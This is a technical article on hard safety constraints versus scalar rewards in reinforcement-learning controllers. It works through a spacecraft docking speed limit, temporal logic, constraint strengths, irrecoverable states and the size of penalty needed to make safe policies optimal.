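# Hard logical safety constraints and scalar rewards for reinforcement-learning controllers, and the problem of verifying them

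## Reinforcement-learning controllers and a spacecraft docking example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The approach suits tasks such as spacecraft manoeuvres, where outcomes are easy to score but the right actions are hard to specify in advance. According to Tech Briefs' *Motion in Space*, a team at the Naval Research Lab used reinforcement learning to train NASA's free-flying Astrobee robot to dock in microgravity without human help.

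Besides a reward to maximize, engineers usually have hard constraints, which every possible run must satisfy. For example, a spacecraft near another spacecraft must never exceed its speed limit, and a car must never run into the car in front. No amount of reward makes up for a breach. Formal verification means proving statements of this kind about programs and machines, and since the late 2010s some work in the field has focused on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Proofs about these controllers are difficult because the controller is usually a neural network, with no line of code that contains the instruction to slow down, and the reward used to train it may not have included the constraint in any useful form.

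### Decision process, policy and return

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. In the definition that Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give, it consists of a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state:

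sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from the distribution on the right. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. If the physics is deterministic, P puts probability one on a single next state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions:

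aₜ = π(sₜ)

The general definition also allows a policy to depend on the whole history and to choose actions at random, but Goodall and colleagues note that a policy without memory is enough to maximise reward. In engineering terms, the policy is the controller, and the physical system (or the mathematical model of it) is the plant. The controller and plant act on each other at every step, forming the closed loop. One run of the closed loop produces a trace, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a safety requirement is a statement about traces.

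To say which policy is best, the model adds a reward R(s, a) for each state and action and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected discounted return of a policy is then

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything random. An optimal policy is one with the largest J. Note how much this number compresses: it sums over time and averages over traces, so two policies with the same J can behave quite differently on any particular trace.

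The discount factor determines how much less a reward counts toward the return the later it arrives. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained docking controllers with γ = 0.968559 and one decision per second. With these settings, a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 4% of its undiscounted value.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and training searches for weights with a high return:

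maximise J(πθ) over θ

The docking studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm collects a batch of simulated runs, adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Kresse and colleagues trained each docking controller for two million simulated steps, or about 23 days of flight at one second per step. The networks are small by current standards, but an earlier docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 units each still has 65,536 weights between those layers alone, and none of them has a meaning that an engineer could inspect.

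### Training, testing and proof

According to Kresse and colleagues, empirically optimising a reward provides no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) write in *SCoCaT*, a paper on learned docking, that policies routinely collect return while violating physical limits when their reward is "shaped" with extra terms to guide learning.

Testing by simulation means choosing starting states, running the closed loop from each and looking for a violation of the specification. Falsification methods direct this search towards runs that are likely to violate it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe falsification as effective at finding bugs, but a search that finds no violation guarantees nothing. A proof covers every trace that the model allows, including those nobody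 thought to try. When a proof attempt fails, some methods return a counterexample, a concrete trace that violates the specification. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, obtained one for an older docking controller, in which the spacecraft started nearly motionless about 0.74 m from the target, moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps.

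A million simulations without a breach do not prove that a controller is safe. Suppose an engineer draws a million starting states at random and sees no breach. If a fraction p of all starts led to a breach, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs would be (1 − p)ᴺ. With N at one million and p at three in a million, that chance is about 5%. The experiment therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that at most about three starts in a million lead to a breach, and only for starts drawn in the same way. More runs without a breach would lower this bound, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

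Simulations also cover the starting region sparsely. The docking task has four numbers in its state, and Kresse and colleagues start it from a region 50 m wide in each position and 0.56 m/s wide in each velocity. An even grid of a million points over that region has about 32 points along each axis, so neighbouring points are about 1.6 m and 0.018 m/s apart, and the states between them go untested. A bound on how quickly neighbouring runs can diverge would cover these gaps, and the simulations would then settle whether the controller is safe throughout the region. But deriving such a bound means proving a theorem about the network and the plant over hundreds of steps, which is itself verification work.

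Kresse and colleagues met the problem on a different task, steering a car around two obstacles. Their controller produced no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the formal analysis could not certify it and flagged a possible violation after three steps. The violation may not be real, because the analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, and that set may be larger than necessary. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the flagged regions reflect rare behaviour that the simulations missed or only this overestimate, so neither the simulations nor the failed proof settles whether the controller is safe.

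Simulation is still useful after a proof succeeds. Mandal and colleagues simulated their verified controller from random starting points as a sanity check, which can catch mistakes in how the problem was encoded. Any proof also applies only to the system as modelled, so if the equations misdescribe the spacecraft, the proof may be of little help even though it remains valid.

### The docking task

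The example comes from a set of benchmark environments that Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published in 2022. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which describes the research programme that produced the benchmarks, lists three docking problems among them. The planar one has become a common test for verification methods. In it, a spacecraft called the deputy has to approach and dock with a passive one called the chief. All motion takes place in the plane of the chief's orbit, and the coordinates move with the chief, so it stays at the origin. The x axis points away from the Earth and the y axis points in the direction of flight.

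The state (x, y, vx, vy) consists of two positions in metres and two velocities in metres per second. The action is a pair of thrust forces (Fx, Fy), each between −1 and 1 newton. In Kresse and colleagues' version, the controller picks a new thrust once a second and the thrusters hold it until the next decision. The deputy has a mass m of 12 kg, so full thrust along one axis changes the velocity by about 0.083 m/s each second.

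Between decisions the deputy obeys the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation to the relative motion of two objects in nearby orbits:

acceleration in x = 3n²x + 2n·vy + Fx/m

acceleration in y = −2n·vx + Fy/m

The constant n is the mean motion, the angular rate at which the chief circles the Earth, here 0.001027 rad/s, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. A deputy above or below the chief's orbit drifts further away from it, motion along one axis causes a slight acceleration along the other, and thrust adds acceleration along each axis. At 100 m and 0.4 m/s, each orbital term is less than 0.001 m/s², about a hundredth of the acceleration one thruster can produce, but the effects add up because an approach takes minutes.

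Linear dynamics make proofs easier because an exact formula gives the next state from the current one. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions behind the linear model: both craft are rigid and behave as points, the chief's orbit is circular, the fuel burned is negligible compared with the deputy's mass, and the two craft are far closer to each other than to the Earth. Most of the difficulty in a proof comes from the neural network in the control loop, which is not linear.

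Docking means reaching a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. Mandal and colleagues replace the circle with a square of side 0.7 m, because their tools handle straight edges more easily. The square's corners lie 0.495 m from the centre, so a spacecraft that reaches the square has also reached the circle.

The safety rule is a speed limit that tightens on approach:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

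with speed in metres per second and distance to the chief in metres. At 100 m the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 100, about 0.405 m/s. At 5 m, the distance from which Mandal and colleagues begin their training runs, it is about 0.210 m/s. At the chief itself it falls to 0.2 m/s, the highest permitted docking speed. As Dunlap and colleagues explain, the rule forces the deputy to slow down as it closes in, so that it does not crash.

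Orbital mechanics suggest a reason for the slope of 2n. With its engines off, a deputy can circle the chief indefinitely on certain closed ellipses, which serve as parking orbits if something breaks. The equations that Dunlap and colleagues give for these ellipses imply that, within the orbital plane, the deputy's speed never exceeds 2n times its distance to the chief. A speed limit with slope 2n therefore allows all the planar parking orbits. For docking in three dimensions, where the ellipses can tilt, Dunlap and colleagues use a slope of 4n.

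In the starting region of Kresse and colleagues, x and y each lie between 70 and 120 m and each velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, which is 0.007 m/s below the limit of 0.403 m/s at the nearest corner, 99 m from the origin. One second of full thrust on both axes in the direction of travel adds 0.118 m/s, so a single bad first action can break the rule.

The docking bonus is also heavily discounted at the start of the approach. A deputy flying straight in from 100 m, at the speed limit the whole way, would take about 340 seconds and so make about 340 decisions. With γ = 0.968559, a bonus for docking at the end of that flight is worth about 0.002% of its face value at the start. A reward consisting of the bonus alone would give training almost no signal, which is one reason the benchmark's reward also has terms for change in distance, thrust use and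 the speed limit.

### One rule in three forms

There is more than one way to put the speed rule to a controller. As a formula over all traces, it reads: for every trace that begins in an allowed starting state, and at every time t in that trace,

speed(t) ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance(t)

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, has a single symbol for "at every time". Kresse and colleagues require the inequality to hold both when the controller makes a decision and between decisions.

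As a penalty, the rule becomes one more term in the reward: at each step on which the deputy is above the limit, the reward changes by

−0.1 − 0.1 × (speed − limit)

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) lists these figures for exceeding the maximum velocity in its version of the docking task, where the penalty for a crash is 1.

As a limit on average violations, the rule takes a cost C, equal to 1 on a step that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and asks for the highest return among policies that satisfy

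E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γc C(s₁, a₁) + γc² C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

where γc is a discount factor for costs and d is a threshold that the designer picks. Goodall and colleagues call the resulting model a constrained Markov decision process and describe it as the most popular way of posing safe reinforcement learning. Arora and colleagues start from a version of it for a small satellite with tighter limits, in which the probability of violating each constraint has to stay below a set bound.

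Suppose the deputy exceeds the speed limit by 0.01 m/s on only one step of a 400-step flight. The formula is false of that trace, and one such trace is enough to fail the controller. The penalty is 0.101, which the reward for a slightly quicker docking might offset. If every flight were like this one, the deputy would violate the limit on 0.25% of its steps, well within an allowance of, say, 1%. With these numbers, the three forms give different results. The first question about hard constraints and rewards is whether a better choice of penalty or threshold can make the three forms require the same behavior. The second is whether anyone can prove that a given trained controller obeys the strictest form, which covers all traces.

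## What a hard logical constraint requires

A hard constraint specifies a property that any single trace either has or lacks, and requires every trace of the closed loop to have it. The docking speed limit is one such property. "The deputy eventually docks" is another, but it needs different evidence, because no finite stretch of flight can show that the deputy will never dock.

### Safety and liveness

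A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Goodall and colleagues define this precisely using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace after which every continuation violates the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The speed rule meets this definition. The limit at a distance of 20 m is 0.241 m/s, so if the deputy flies at 0.25 m/s there, the flight up to that moment is a bad prefix, and slowing down afterwards does not undo the violation.

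A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and only an infinite trace can violate it. A deputy that has not docked after an hour, for example, may still dock in the next one. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) simulated docking controllers of seven sizes, running each 4,000 times for at most 2,000 steps, starting at rest within 10 m of the chief on each axis. The smallest network, with two layers of four units, obeyed the speed rule in every run but docked in only 10% of them. The other 90% violate "dock within 2,000 steps" but not "eventually dock". Adding the deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because 2,000 steps without docking form a bad prefix. Engineers usually want a deadline anyway, since fuel is limited.

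### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for both kinds of property. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false in each state. A labelling function assigns to every state the propositions that hold there. For the docking task two are enough: *slow*, meaning that the speed is within the limit, and *docked*. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), the logic has four operators for time:

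| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step |

The speed rule is G *slow*, the docking goal is F *docked*, and the whole task is G *slow* ∧ F *docked*. Small changes to a formula can change what it requires. Kresse and colleagues end a run when the deputy docks, so their requirement does not cover what happens afterwards. This resembles *slow* U *docked*, but "until" also requires the deputy to dock eventually. Their certificate doesn't require docking, so a deputy that never docks only has to stay within the speed limit for as long as the analysis runs.

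The order of operators matters too. A deputy that docks, drifts off and docks again forever satisfies G F *docked* ("always, at some later time, docked") but not F G *docked* ("from some time on, always docked"). "The deputy must end up docked" most likely means F G *docked*.

Goodall and colleagues describe a fragment of the logic that expresses only safety properties. It contains propositions and their negations, combined with "and", "or", "next" and "always". It excludes "eventually" and "until". It also excludes the negation of longer formulas, because F p ("eventually p") could otherwise be written as ¬G¬p.

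### From a formula to an automaton

Every formula in the safety fragment has a finite automaton that detects its bad prefixes. The automaton reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a few internal states according to which propositions hold. The automaton for G *slow* has two states, "no violation yet" and "violation". It starts in "no violation yet", stays there while *slow* holds, and moves permanently to "violation" at the first step where *slow* fails.

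A rule that refers to more than one step needs more states. Let *near* mean that the deputy is within 0.01 m/s of its limit, and consider

G (*near* → X ¬*near*)

which forbids the deputy to be near its limit on two successive steps. The automaton has three states: "clear", "warned" and "violation". It starts in "clear". From there a step with *near* leads to "warned" and any other step leaves it in "clear". From "warned", a step without *near* leads back to "clear", and a second step with *near* leads to "violation". If *near* holds on the second, fourth and fifth steps of a flight, the automaton passes through clear, warned, clear, warned and violation.

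The deputy's position and velocity do not record the previous step, which affects whether the deputy is allowed to be near its limit now. Goodall and colleagues therefore pair each state of the plant with the current state of the automaton and treat the pair as a state of a larger decision process, called the product. In the product, obeying the formula means never reaching a pair that contains "violation". Every formula in the safety fragment thus reduces to avoiding a set of bad states, and a controller that observes both parts of the pair needs no further memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a common next step, attaching rewards to the product so that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to satisfy the formula. The rewards may not be equivalent to the formula, however.

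Formulas outside the fragment can need automata that run on infinite traces. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever. The automaton for this task accepts a trace if it passes through a particular state infinitely often, which no observer can confirm in finite time.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL treats time as a series of steps and its propositions as true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) is an extension for real-valued quantities in continuous time. Each proposition compares a function of the state with a threshold, and each temporal operator can carry a time interval. For the docking rule a suitable function is the margin that Dunlap and colleagues use:

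μ = 0.2 + 2n × distance − speed

The formula G[0,400] (μ ≥ 0) then requires the deputy to stay within the limit throughout the first 400 seconds, including the moments between decisions.

A violation can go undetected in those moments. In a car-following task that Kresse and colleagues also use, the controller acts every 0.1 s and the relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², far more than any real car can manage. Suppose the gap to the car in front is 0.1 m, the cars are closing at 5 m/s and the controller brakes as hard as it can. After 0.1 s the gap is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1 m again, so both decision points look safe. Halfway between them the gap is 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.025 m, so the cars have collided.

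STL also assigns each trace a number, the robustness value, which measures how far the trace satisfies or violates the formula. For "always" it is the smallest margin over the interval, and for "eventually" the largest. Take a flight in which the smallest margin occurs at one of these four points:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Limit (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
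| 50 | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.245 | 0.241 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.202 | 0.052 |

The robustness value is −0.004, so the flight violates the rule, even though its four margins have a positive average of 0.022. A flight with a constant margin of 0.01 would have a lower average but obey the rule. A positive robustness value also gives a bound on the disturbance a flight can tolerate. If the smallest margin is 0.013, the flight stays within the limit under any disturbance that changes the margin by less than 0.013 at each moment.

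The size of a robustness value is less reliable when the formula mixes quantities with different units. The robustness of "always slow and eventually docked" is the smaller of two values, one in metres per second and the other in metres. Measuring the docking distance in kilometres instead of metres can change which value is smaller. The sign stays the same, so the units do not affect whether the trace satisfies the formula, but they may well change how a training method that maximises robustness behaves.

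### Four strengths of constraint

Whether a constraint is hard depends on what the designer requires of the whole set of traces, not on the formula alone. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), for example, lists a speed limit of the same form among the secondary objectives of its docking task, alongside saving fuel. Below, τ is a trace, φ is a formula, and τ ⊨ φ means that τ satisfies φ.

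| Strength | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Every trace | τ ⊨ φ for every possible τ | No violation |
| Probability one | Pr(τ ⊨ φ) = 1 | Violating traces with total probability zero |
| Bounded risk | Pr(τ ⊨ φ) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations in a fraction δ of runs |
| Expected cost | E[cost of τ] ≤ d | Any violations whose average cost is at most d |

"Every trace" and "probability one" differ most clearly for liveness. Suppose each docking attempt succeeds with probability one half and the deputy can retry forever. The chance of k failures in a row is 1/2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the deputy eventually docks with probability one. But the trace on which every attempt fails is still possible, so the deputy does not dock on every trace. The difference disappears for safety properties in a finite model, because any possible violation occurs within finitely many steps, each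 with positive probability, and therefore has positive probability itself. Goodall and colleagues treat the two requirements as one, which they call "hard / almost-sure safety", and this is harmless in that setting. The two can differ again with continuous disturbances, because a violation that requires a gust of one exact strength is possible but has probability zero.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the bounded-risk condition a joint chance constraint, because it limits the probability of a violation anywhere in the run. A limit on the risk at each step is much weaker than it looks. If the risk is one in a million per step, the chance of a violation during a docking flight of 400 steps is about 0.04%. But a controller that acts 10 times a second for 1,000 hours takes 36 million steps, which gives 36 expected violations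 at the same risk per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of no violation is about 2 in 10¹⁶. Keeping the risk for the whole period to 1% would require a risk per step of less than 3 in 10 billion.

Constrained Markov decision processes use the expected-cost condition, under which a policy is admissible if its expected cost, discounted by γc, is at most d. Suppose each collision costs 1, there is no discounting, and d is 0.1. The condition then permits one collision in one run of ten, or ten collisions in one run of a hundred. Wachi and colleagues' version also averages over starting states, so it admits a controller that always crashes from a tenth of its starting states and never from the rest.

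At some thresholds, this condition implies one of the stronger ones. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. An undiscounted limit of d = 0.01 on that expected number therefore guarantees a risk of at most 1% per run. At d = 0 the condition is as strong as probability one, provided that no cost is negative, because negative costs would let careful driving on one trace offset a collision on another.

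Discounting breaks the connection because, as Goodall and colleagues point out, a policy can lower its discounted cost by postponing violations. With γc = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step in violation, a controller that breaks the rule at every step from step t onwards has a discounted cost of 0.99ᵗ/0.01, which falls below 0.1 once t reaches 688. In the docking task, with one decision a second, such a controller could obey the speed limit for about eleven and a half minutes, violate it at every later step, and still meet the threshold.

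Another approach is to drop the threshold and look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues define a policy's value for a logical specification as its probability of satisfying that specification. The best available policy may still not be a good one. In a small example from Goodall and colleagues, the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.7.

### Irrecoverable states

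A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s each second. Its stopping distance is 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 m. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the car has not yet violated the constraint "never collide", but even under full braking it will hit the obstacle 2.5 seconds later at 10 m/s. A controller that acts 10 times a second makes 25 more decisions in that time, and none of them can prevent the collision.

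The state at 50 m is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a violation but no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid one. The automaton for "never collide" shows no violation during those 2.5 seconds because it encodes only the formula. Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the plant, here on the brakes, so the same formula rules out different states for a lorry and a sports car.

Kresse and colleagues define the recoverable states through controlled invariance. A set of safe states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some available action avoids a violation during the next step and leads to another state in the set. The largest such set contains all the recoverable states. Everything outside it is what they call the losing set, made up of the violations themselves and the irrecoverable states. For their car-following task the boundary has a simple formula. With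 closing speed v and maximum braking a, the gap has to satisfy

gap > v²/(2a)

The requirement "avoid a gap of zero" has become "avoid any gap from which zero is inevitable". A controller can meet this requirement by looking one step ahead, because from any state inside the set, some action keeps the system inside it. In the example above, checking one step ahead only for actual collisions would not detect the collision until the last tenth of a second. For most plants no such formula is available, and computing the set is hard.

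When the plant is random, which states are irrecoverable also depends on the strength of the constraint. If every action in a state carries at least a 0.1% risk of an eventual violation, that state is irrecoverable under "every trace" and "probability one", but it is acceptable under a bounded-risk constraint with δ = 1% if some policy keeps the risk at or below 1%.

On a normal approach, the deputy can recover from any state within the docking rule's speed limit. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) shows for a related task that a spacecraft can keep certain speed limits for all time if its maximum thrust outweighs the worst acceleration from orbital motion. In the docking task, the deputy must also brake fast enough to follow a limit that falls as it approaches. At 100 m, orbital motion adds at most 0.0003 m/s to its speed each second, and the limit falls by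 at most 0.0008 m/s each second. One thruster can remove 0.083 m/s each second, about 70 times the sum, and both effects shrink as the deputy comes closer. The learned controller may still fail to take the right action. A rule that limited only the speed at contact would also allow irrecoverable states. A deputy approaching at 2 m/s would need 24 m to slow to 0.2 m/s with one thruster, so anywhere closer it would be in an irrecoverable state without having broken the rule.

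Once a state is irrecoverable, the constraint cannot be used to choose between actions. A car that brakes and hits an obstacle at 10 m/s violates "never collide" just as much as one that does not brake and hits it at 30 m/s. An engineer who wants the slower crash has to specify that preference separately, in the reward or in another rule for emergencies.

### Vacuous, unsatisfiable and wrongly written constraints

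A hard constraint separates controllers that satisfy it from those that do not, but it does not rank the ones that satisfy it. A deputy that never moves obeys the speed rule, and holding still 100 m above the chief takes less than 0.004 N of thrust, which it can easily produce. The smallest network tested by Mandal and colleagues came close to this kind of safety, always keeping to the limit but rarely docking. Networks with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 units docked every time but obeyed the limit in only 11%, 30% and 5% of runs, respectively. Reporting only the docking rate or only the rate of obeying the limit would therefore misrepresent these controllers.

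Conditional rules can have the same problem. "Whenever the deputy is docked, it is moving at less than 0.2 m/s" holds for any deputy that never docks. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. One remedy is to also require that the condition occurs, here by adding F *docked* with a deadline.

At the other extreme, a constraint can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose random disturbances change the deputy's speed at each step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.001 m/s. A normal distribution has no upper bound, so at every step the disturbance has some chance of exceeding any given margin. No controller can then obey the speed limit on every trace, or even with probability one, and every state is irrecoverable.

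Designers can respond by accepting some risk or by assuming a bound on the disturbance. If the controller restores a margin of 0.005 m/s before each step, which is five standard deviations, the chance of a violation is about 3 in 10 million per step, or 0.01% over a 400-step flight. Over 36 million steps, the expected number of violations would be about ten. If the model instead limits each push to 0.004 m/s, the controller can satisfy the rule on every trace. The proof would not cover a stronger push in reality, so the safety claim depends partly on the judgment of whoever chose the bound.

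Some constraints fail because a proposition has no exact definition. *Slow* is an inequality in four numbers. Even *docked* varies: it means within 0.5 m of the chief in the benchmark, but within 10 m and at less than 0.2 m/s in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*. Both versions are at least precise. Now take the rule

G (*pedestrian ahead* → X *braking*)

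for a car that observes the road through a camera. Nobody can write down the set of images that contain a pedestrian ahead. In practice a second neural network would supply the proposition, and the formula would then relate the output of that network to the brakes. If the network misses a pedestrian, the "if" part is false and the car satisfies the rule while driving on. A proof of the formula would be correct and would not protect the pedestrian; how often perception fails in this way is an empirical matter outside the logic.

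In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) try to repair specifications that are too coarse. In one of their examples, an agent has to pass through a middle region of a nine-room map on the way to a goal, but the region includes a trap. An agent that enters the trap satisfies the first half of the task but cannot get out to reach the goal. Their method, AutoSpec, samples traces, finds the part of the task where learned policies fail too often, and adjusts the specification there, for example by excluding the trap from the region. They prove that any trace that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one.

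That guarantee preserves what the original specification got right, along with some of its mistakes. AutoSpec can remove a trap that causes failures in the samples. It cannot permit a safe route that the original formula forbade by mistake, and nothing prompts it to forbid a dangerous route that the formula allowed and the policy completed successfully.

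## When a penalty in the reward enforces a constraint

A return is a sum over all steps, so, like the average margin in the previous section, it can be high on a run that breaks a rule. Compare two runs of four steps, where a negative margin is a violation:

| Run | Margins | Smallest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

A controller trained to maximise the sum of the margins would prefer run B.

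A penalty for negative margins can reverse the order of the two runs, and here any penalty above 1 is enough. But if both runs last 400 steps and run B has a margin of 0.5 on all but one of them, the penalty has to exceed 159.4. The penalty needed depends on how much reward the controller can collect in the rest of the run, so a designer needs an upper bound on that amount.

### Added rewards that leave the optimum unchanged

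Some added rewards have no effect on which policy is best, however large they are. Engineers often reward intermediate progress to help training along, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of it that never changes the optimal policies. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds the reward

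F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trace, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

A speed penalty of this form would be useless, because if the optimal policy speeds without the penalty, it is still optimal with it. Let Φ be −1 when the deputy is above its speed limit and 0 otherwise. The step that takes the deputy over the limit then subtracts γ from the reward, and the step that brings it back adds 1. If the violation lasts one step, the 1 arrives one step after the penalty, so it is discounted to γ and cancels the penalty exactly. Longer violations also add up to zero, because each further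 step above the limit adds 1 − γ.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the plant, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimum is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Some other changes, such as adding a small enough penalty, may still preserve it in a particular plant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

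Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning by changing where it starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping that does not preserve the optimum. For example, suppose the deputy receives a reward of 1 for each metre by which it reduces its distance to the chief. This looks like a potential-based reward with Φ equal to minus the distance, but it lacks the factor γ. With γ = 0.968559, it equals the potential-based reward minus about 0.031 per metre of remaining distance at every step. At 100 m the penalty is about 3.1 per second, and the deputy can reduce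 it only by arriving sooner. The reward was meant as guidance, but it also encourages the deputy to fly fast, which works against the speed limit.

### The price of a small risk

A penalty that enforces a constraint has to change the optimum. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10, with a probability p of a violation, or a safe route worth 8. With a penalty of K for a violation, the short route is worth 10 − pK on average, so the robot prefers the safe route only if

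K > 2/p

To deter the short route, the penalty has to exceed 20 when the risk is one in ten, and two million when it is one in a million. For any finite penalty, some risks are small enough to be worth taking. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, the short route is still worthwhile whenever its risk is below 0.2%.

A penalty can still enforce a constraint. If the designer knows the plant and the smallest risk in it is one in a thousand, a penalty of 2,001 is enough to make the safe choice optimal. The impossibility results in the next section arise when the designer must fix the penalty without a lower limit on the risks. The positive results all assume something that rules out violations with an arbitrarily small expected penalty.

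### Deterministic plants

In a deterministic plant, an action either leads to a violation or leaves a way to avoid one, so the controller has no small probabilities of violation to exploit. Discounting can still make the penalty small if the violation happens late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, therefore assume that after any unsafe action, a violation follows within H steps whatever the controller does next. For training, they also change the plant so that once a violation occurs, the state never changes again and the controller receives −K at every later step.

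Let all other rewards lie between rmin and rmax. After a safe action, the controller can stay safe forever, so its best return is at least

rmin/(1 − γ)

After an unsafe action, the best it can hope for is the highest reward for H steps, followed by the penalty forever:

[rmax(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

The safe action is always better if the second quantity is smaller than the first, which gives

K > (rmax − rmin)/γᴴ − rmax

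For rewards between 0 and 1 the condition is K > 1/γᴴ − 1. With γ = 0.99 it requires:

| Steps to violation, H | Penalty per step, K | Total penalty, K/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The bound grows exponentially with H because a penalty H steps away is discounted to γᴴ of its value, while the rewards collected before it count almost in full.

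For many physical systems, H is small. The car from the previous section, travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², needs 3.75 seconds to stop. If it cannot stop in time, it hits the obstacle within those 3.75 seconds, or 38 decisions at ten per second. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.47 per step is enough. A slower system, such as a tank that overflows an hour after a valve opens, needs a much larger penalty or a discount factor closer to 1.

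On a normal approach in the docking task, the deputy can recover from any state within the speed limit, so an unsafe action breaks the limit almost at once. With H = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and the docking discount factor, the bound is 0.032 per step, or 1.03 in total. But the argument assumes that the penalty continues forever after a violation. The docking penalty, about 0.1 for each step above the limit, stops as soon as the deputy slows down, and the deputy can still collect the rest of its rewards.

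Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that allows the run to continue. Their plant is deterministic with n states and no negative rewards, and each step in an unsafe state gives

−rmax/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

in place of the usual reward. The proof rests on the fact that some optimal policy needs no memory. Under such a policy, a run that reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, since otherwise it would have repeated a state and would be going round a safe loop forever. Discounting therefore leaves the first penalty larger than rmax/(1 − γ), the most that all the other rewards could add up to, and the return is negative. A safe policy never has a negative return. The sign of the best achievable return thus shows whether a safe policy exists, and if one does, the penalised optimum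 is the best of the safe policies.

This penalty is impractical when there are many states. A docking model with a million states would need a penalty of about 10¹³⁸⁷⁵ times the largest reward, which is far too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replace n with the maximum number of steps in a run. For 400 steps and their discount factor of 0.995, the penalty is then about 1,500 times the largest reward. With the lower discount factor used for docking, it would be about 11 million times. These are worst-case figures, and a much smaller penalty may be enough for a given task. However, no theorem of this kind covers the 0.1 in the docking reward.

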